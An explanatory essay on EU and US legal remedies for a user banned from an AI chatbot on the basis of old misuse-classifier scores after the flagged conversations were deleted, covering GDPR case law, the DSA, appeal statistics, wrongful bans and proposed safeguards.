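In October 2023, the social network X restricted the account of a user named Mekić after its software flagged one of his posts as a possible breach of its child abuse policy. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other users couldn't find his account, according to Pinsent Masons. When a court ordered X to hand over its internal moderation notes, X blacked out large parts, saying they were trade secrets.

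The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on those redactions on 14 April 2026, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a set of questions to the Dutch government by Kathmann and Dassen (2026). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's reasons for the redactions. X had claimed that disclosing its labels would help people get around its systems, but it couldn't show how disclosing them to this user would do so. The court let X leave out employees' names. It also let X leave out the exact times of automated actions, since bots could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond, but X still had to give the day of each action.

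The tester only needs the date of each flag to match it with an invoice. His provider has a better argument for secrecy than X did, because an attacker who knew which requests were flagged could reword later ones. That argument is weaker for flags from 2024, especially if the provider has since replaced the classifier.

### Whether the ban is an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. In C-634/21, the main *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scoring, the CJEU (2023) identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

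The case began when a woman the court called OQ asked the credit agency SCHUFA to disclose and erase information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself a decision, because banks drew "strongly" on it and almost always refused applicants with low scores. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said its score was only preparation for a decision, and the bank couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

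The tester's ban was fully automatic, so it meets the first two conditions. It would be harder to classify if an employee had looked at the total of 12 and clicked "confirm". EU regulators' guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data, and an employee who sees only six numbers could hardly consider all the relevant data. The tester could also argue from *SCHUFA* that the score had already determined the outcome. But that case involved two separate companies, and the court was worried about a gap between them, so its reasoning may not extend to a reviewer inside the same company.

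*SCHUFA* would apply more directly if the provider shared its scores. If a second AI company refused nearly everyone with a total above 12, the first company's calculation of that total would probably count as a decision.

Whether a ban is significant enough depends on the user. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit and automated recruitment as examples of significant effects, and losing a chatbot used for recipes is much less serious than either. The tester has a stronger case because he uses the chatbot to earn his living. But he could subscribe to a competitor the same afternoon, and a court might decide that the ban is not significant enough for that reason, unless the competitor's model was much worse at his work.

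Two cases suggest that the threshold for a significant effect under Article 22 isn't very high. In a case the CJEU decided in 2025, a woman had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The Austrian courts treated the refusal as an automated decision, although nobody asked the CJEU to rule on whether it was significant enough. In the second case, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Article 22 when it ordered X to explain a restriction that reduced the visibility of Mekić's account. A complete ban is more severe. No ruling appears to have applied Article 22 to a chatbot ban.

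If Article 22 does apply, the decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the user gave explicit consent. The provider would probably rely on the contract, and would then have to let the tester reach a human, give his side and contest the decision. A contract isn't enough if the decision uses health data, so the self-harm label on the worried father's account would be a risky basis for an automatic ban.

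### Explaining the procedure actually applied

The phone contract case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The woman, CK, was refused the contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The credit company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

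The court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested telling the person how much different data would have changed the result.

The tester's provider could explain the ban in two sentences without any conversation text: "We closed your account because six cyber misuse flags brought your total to 12. Without the five flags from 2024, the total would have been 2, and your account would still be open."

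That explains how the scores led to the ban, but not why the 2024 conversations got those scores. The court distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check that the underlying data is correct, and the right to check depends on access to the data. For the 2024 flags, that data was the deleted text. The tester therefore still has a right to an explanation, but the provider has nothing left that would let him test it.

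A provider also can't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the user may see. A judge could therefore inspect the weights, the threshold and any known faults in the 2024 classifier.

### Freezing the evidence before it disappears

Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require a company to store their data without otherwise using it. They can do this, for example, when the company no longer needs the data but they need it for a legal claim. If the tester had invoked this right in January 2026, the provider would have had to keep the five conversations past their normal deletion dates.

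He had no reason to do so, because nobody had told him about the flags. By December, it was too late to use Article 18 for the old text, because it can't restore deleted data. He can still ask the provider to freeze the December conversation, the six scores, the classifier's test results and any chat he deleted within the past few weeks. He should ask on the day of the ban, because ordinary deletion continues while he waits for a reply.

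Another ground applies when someone disputes the accuracy of data. The provider must then stop using the data while it checks. It can't check the 2024 flags because the text is gone. The GDPR doesn't say what should happen next, but it makes the provider, as controller, responsible for showing that its data is accurate, so a provider that chose to delete the text has a weak case for relying on the score.

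Deleting the scores during the dispute wouldn't necessarily end a lawsuit. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's score, and the court still answered the questions about whether the scoring was lawful.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, requires a hosting service that suspends someone over their content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons. Under Article 20, an online platform must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it can't leave the outcome entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body.

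These rules have already helped users of social networks. The Amsterdam District Court found that X had failed to give one user proper reasons for hiding his content, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. The court also found that X's help centre didn't let users communicate with the company effectively, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

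It is less clear whether Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA cover a private chat. A chatbot provider resembles a hosting service because it stores conversations at the user's request. But the DSA defines an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public, and the tester's chats were private. On that reading, he could demand reasons under Article 17 but couldn't use the complaint system under Article 20.

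On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both retrieves information and composes answers (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

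ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA does little for banned users, because Article 20 applies to online platforms, a separate category. The designation requires OpenAI, from January 2027, to assess risks to society, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

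OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself among the services it covers. OpenAI lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act's complaint rules (Article 20), but the letter doesn't specify which ones. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. It mentions action against accounts but doesn't make clear whether that includes bans over private chats.

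Even if both articles covered the tester, they would apply too late. A silent flag doesn't restrict anyone, so the provider had no duty to give reasons in 2024, when the text still existed.

### Remedies in the United States

An American tester would have fewer rights. No federal law gives people a general right to contest automated decisions, and terms of service usually give providers wide discretion to close accounts. Courts have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to dismiss many lawsuits by people banned from social networks, though they haven't settled how far it protects AI companies.

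Californians can ask to see inferences about themselves and to correct inaccurate personal information. New state rules on automated decisions take effect for businesses in January 2027, but they cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, not the loss of a chatbot account.

US credit law handles missing evidence better. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if someone disputes an item in a credit report and the agency can't verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. Most negative items also expire after seven years, the same as Anthropic's maximum for scores. The Act doesn't cover a score that an AI provider uses only for its own decisions, but lawmakers could copy the rule. The tester could then dispute the five old flags, and his total would fall to 2 because the provider couldn't verify them.

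A US company must also preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. As with Article 18, this duty doesn't help a banned user if routine deletion had already removed the text.

### Appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most people will use the company's appeal process. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, and says replies are taking longer than normal. Users banned from consumer plans for breaking the usage policy can also export their data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The option to delete the account is on the same screen as the appeal form, so someone angry about a ban could easily erase the conversations that would have cleared them.

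OpenAI asks users who appeal for their account ID and any relevant context, through a link in its notification email or a separate form. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, and may reassess its decision if they appeal. Neither company promises to show users the flags behind a ban. The tester might therefore spend his whole appeal defending the December conversation without knowing that most of his score came from 2024.

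Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026. The table compares them with figures for late 2024, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and for late 2025. The late 2025 ban count comes from Anthropic, and the appeal figures for that period come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign site that repeats the company's data.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
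|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase or publish how many bans relied on old scores.

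OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's EU reports include spreadsheets on moderation and complaints, but they count some warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions isn't a count of bans.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 10.6% figure doesn't show what share of Anthropic's bans were mistakes, because more than 96% of banned users never appealed. Many of them may have run fake accounts and known why they were banned, while others may have been innocent and opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing. The ban total also includes people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country, and those bans are unrelated to misuse scores.

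The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of all bans. If the success rate among appeals applied to all bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The true number could be between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or outside that range.

The success rate also depends on how well reviewers can recognise a mistake. Let $q$ be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users, $d$ the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrongful ban, and $m$ the chance that a reviewer reverses a correct one. The share of appeals that succeed is

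$$r = qd + (1-q)m$$

If reviewers never reverse a correct ban ($m = 0$) and recognise 90% of mistaken bans ($d = 0.9$), a reversal rate $r$ of 10.6% implies that about 12% of appeals come from wrongly banned users. If reviewers recognise only 30% of mistaken bans, the share is about 35%. Deleting text earlier would probably lower $d$, so the reversal rate could fall while the appeals process got worse at catching mistakes.

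### Documented wrongful bans

Some bans were mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a financial technology company, leaving 60 employees without Claude for about 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the company received a vague notice about the usage policy and a link to a form. Belo's chief executive complained publicly, and Anthropic restored access. The ban was reportedly a false positive, and OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records it as a malfunction. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic restored access because of the appeal or the publicity.

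OpenAI has acknowledged that an issue caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that the incident occurred on 5 June 2026 and lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that appeals were being denied after a bug had deactivated accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked affected users to contact support. If the complaint is accurate, some of the rejected appeals may have been justified.

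The case most like the tester's is unverified. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in candidates' résumés. The recruiter appealed and received a standard rejection that ruled out further requests. The story is plausible because Anthropic's classifiers have made similar mistakes with résumés.

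No public case appears to involve a ban based on old scores after the scored text had been deleted. This is weak evidence that such bans don't happen, because users who never see their scores can't know whether they contributed to a ban.

### Five ways to deal with missing evidence

| Remedy | Effect on the tester's case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Report each flag and keep its text until the appeal period ends | He could have contested each flag in 2024 | Attackers learn what the classifier detects |
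| Store a short reason and the classifier version | The reviewer would have some context | The reason may repeat the classifier's mistake |
| Give users copies that the provider can verify | He could prove what he typed | Few people would keep them |
| Ban nobody on scores alone | A reviewer would have to find a violation in readable text | Thinly spread misuse is harder to stop |
| Delete scores with the text | His total would be 2 | The provider loses older patterns |

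Telling users about each flag would help most, because they could dispute it while both sides can still read the conversation. The provider could allow six months for an appeal, as the DSA does, and then delete the text if the user hasn't appealed. It could give only the date and general category of each flag, so that the notices help attackers less. But millions of notices about minor flags would annoy users, so a provider might leave some flags unreported and count only the reported ones towards a ban.

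A short reason for a flag takes little space to store. For one of the tester's flags, it might be "asked for a script to guess passwords on a company login page; named the company as a client". The second half would help him a great deal, but a classifier looking for signs of harm might leave it out, so the provider should instruct the model to record any innocent explanation the user gave. A reason of around 30 tokens could hold roughly a hundred times as much information as a label, so it would also expose more in a leak.

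User-held copies need protection against forgery, since a fraudster could edit an old chat to add a client's permission. The provider could prevent this when it makes a flag by computing

$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, m)$$

where $m$ is the conversation, $r$ is a long random number joined to it, and $H$ is a hash function. The user gets $m$ and $r$, while the provider keeps only $c$. If the user appeals years later, the provider recomputes the hash from the user's file. A match shows that nobody has changed the text. Without $r$, someone who steals $c$ can't test guesses about what the conversation contained. The method fails if the user has lost the file, or deleted it because the conversation was private.

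A rule against decisions based only on scores would still let the provider use old flags to choose which users' recent conversations to review. In the tester's case, a reviewer would read the December conversation, see an ordinary security test and leave the account open. The rule suits misuse monitors, whose measured false positive rates are far too high for automatic bans. It works less well against an attacker whose readable conversations all look harmless. In such cases, the provider could limit the account's access to the riskiest features instead of closing it.

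Deleting scores along with the text is the simplest remedy and the easiest for outsiders to audit. Under Anthropic's limits, this would still leave up to two years of history, which is enough to show a pattern for most regular users.

### Business customers may still have the text

If the tester worked for a security firm with customer-held storage, his employer could open the flagged conversations itself. In an appeal to OpenAI under Private Safety Processing, the firm could send the December conversation and the client's contract, along with the 2024 conversations if it had kept them. The firm decides how long to keep conversations, so it could keep them for the seven years that a provider might keep the scores.

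An employee depends on the employer to do this. A firm that wanted to avoid trouble with its provider might blame the tester and close the case, and he might have no copy of the conversations. He could ask the firm for his personal data under Article 15, but the firm is entitled to withhold any clients' secrets the conversations contain.

Ordinary business accounts don't have the same protection. Belo's staff relied on conversation histories stored in Claude, so the ban also cut them off from records they might have needed for an appeal. One person's activity can also affect colleagues, because Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account.

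A freelance tester on a consumer plan can get some of the same protection by exporting the relevant conversations at the end of each job and storing them alongside the client's written permission. The provider might still question whether an exported file is genuine, but the tester would have better evidence than his memory to show a reviewer or a judge.
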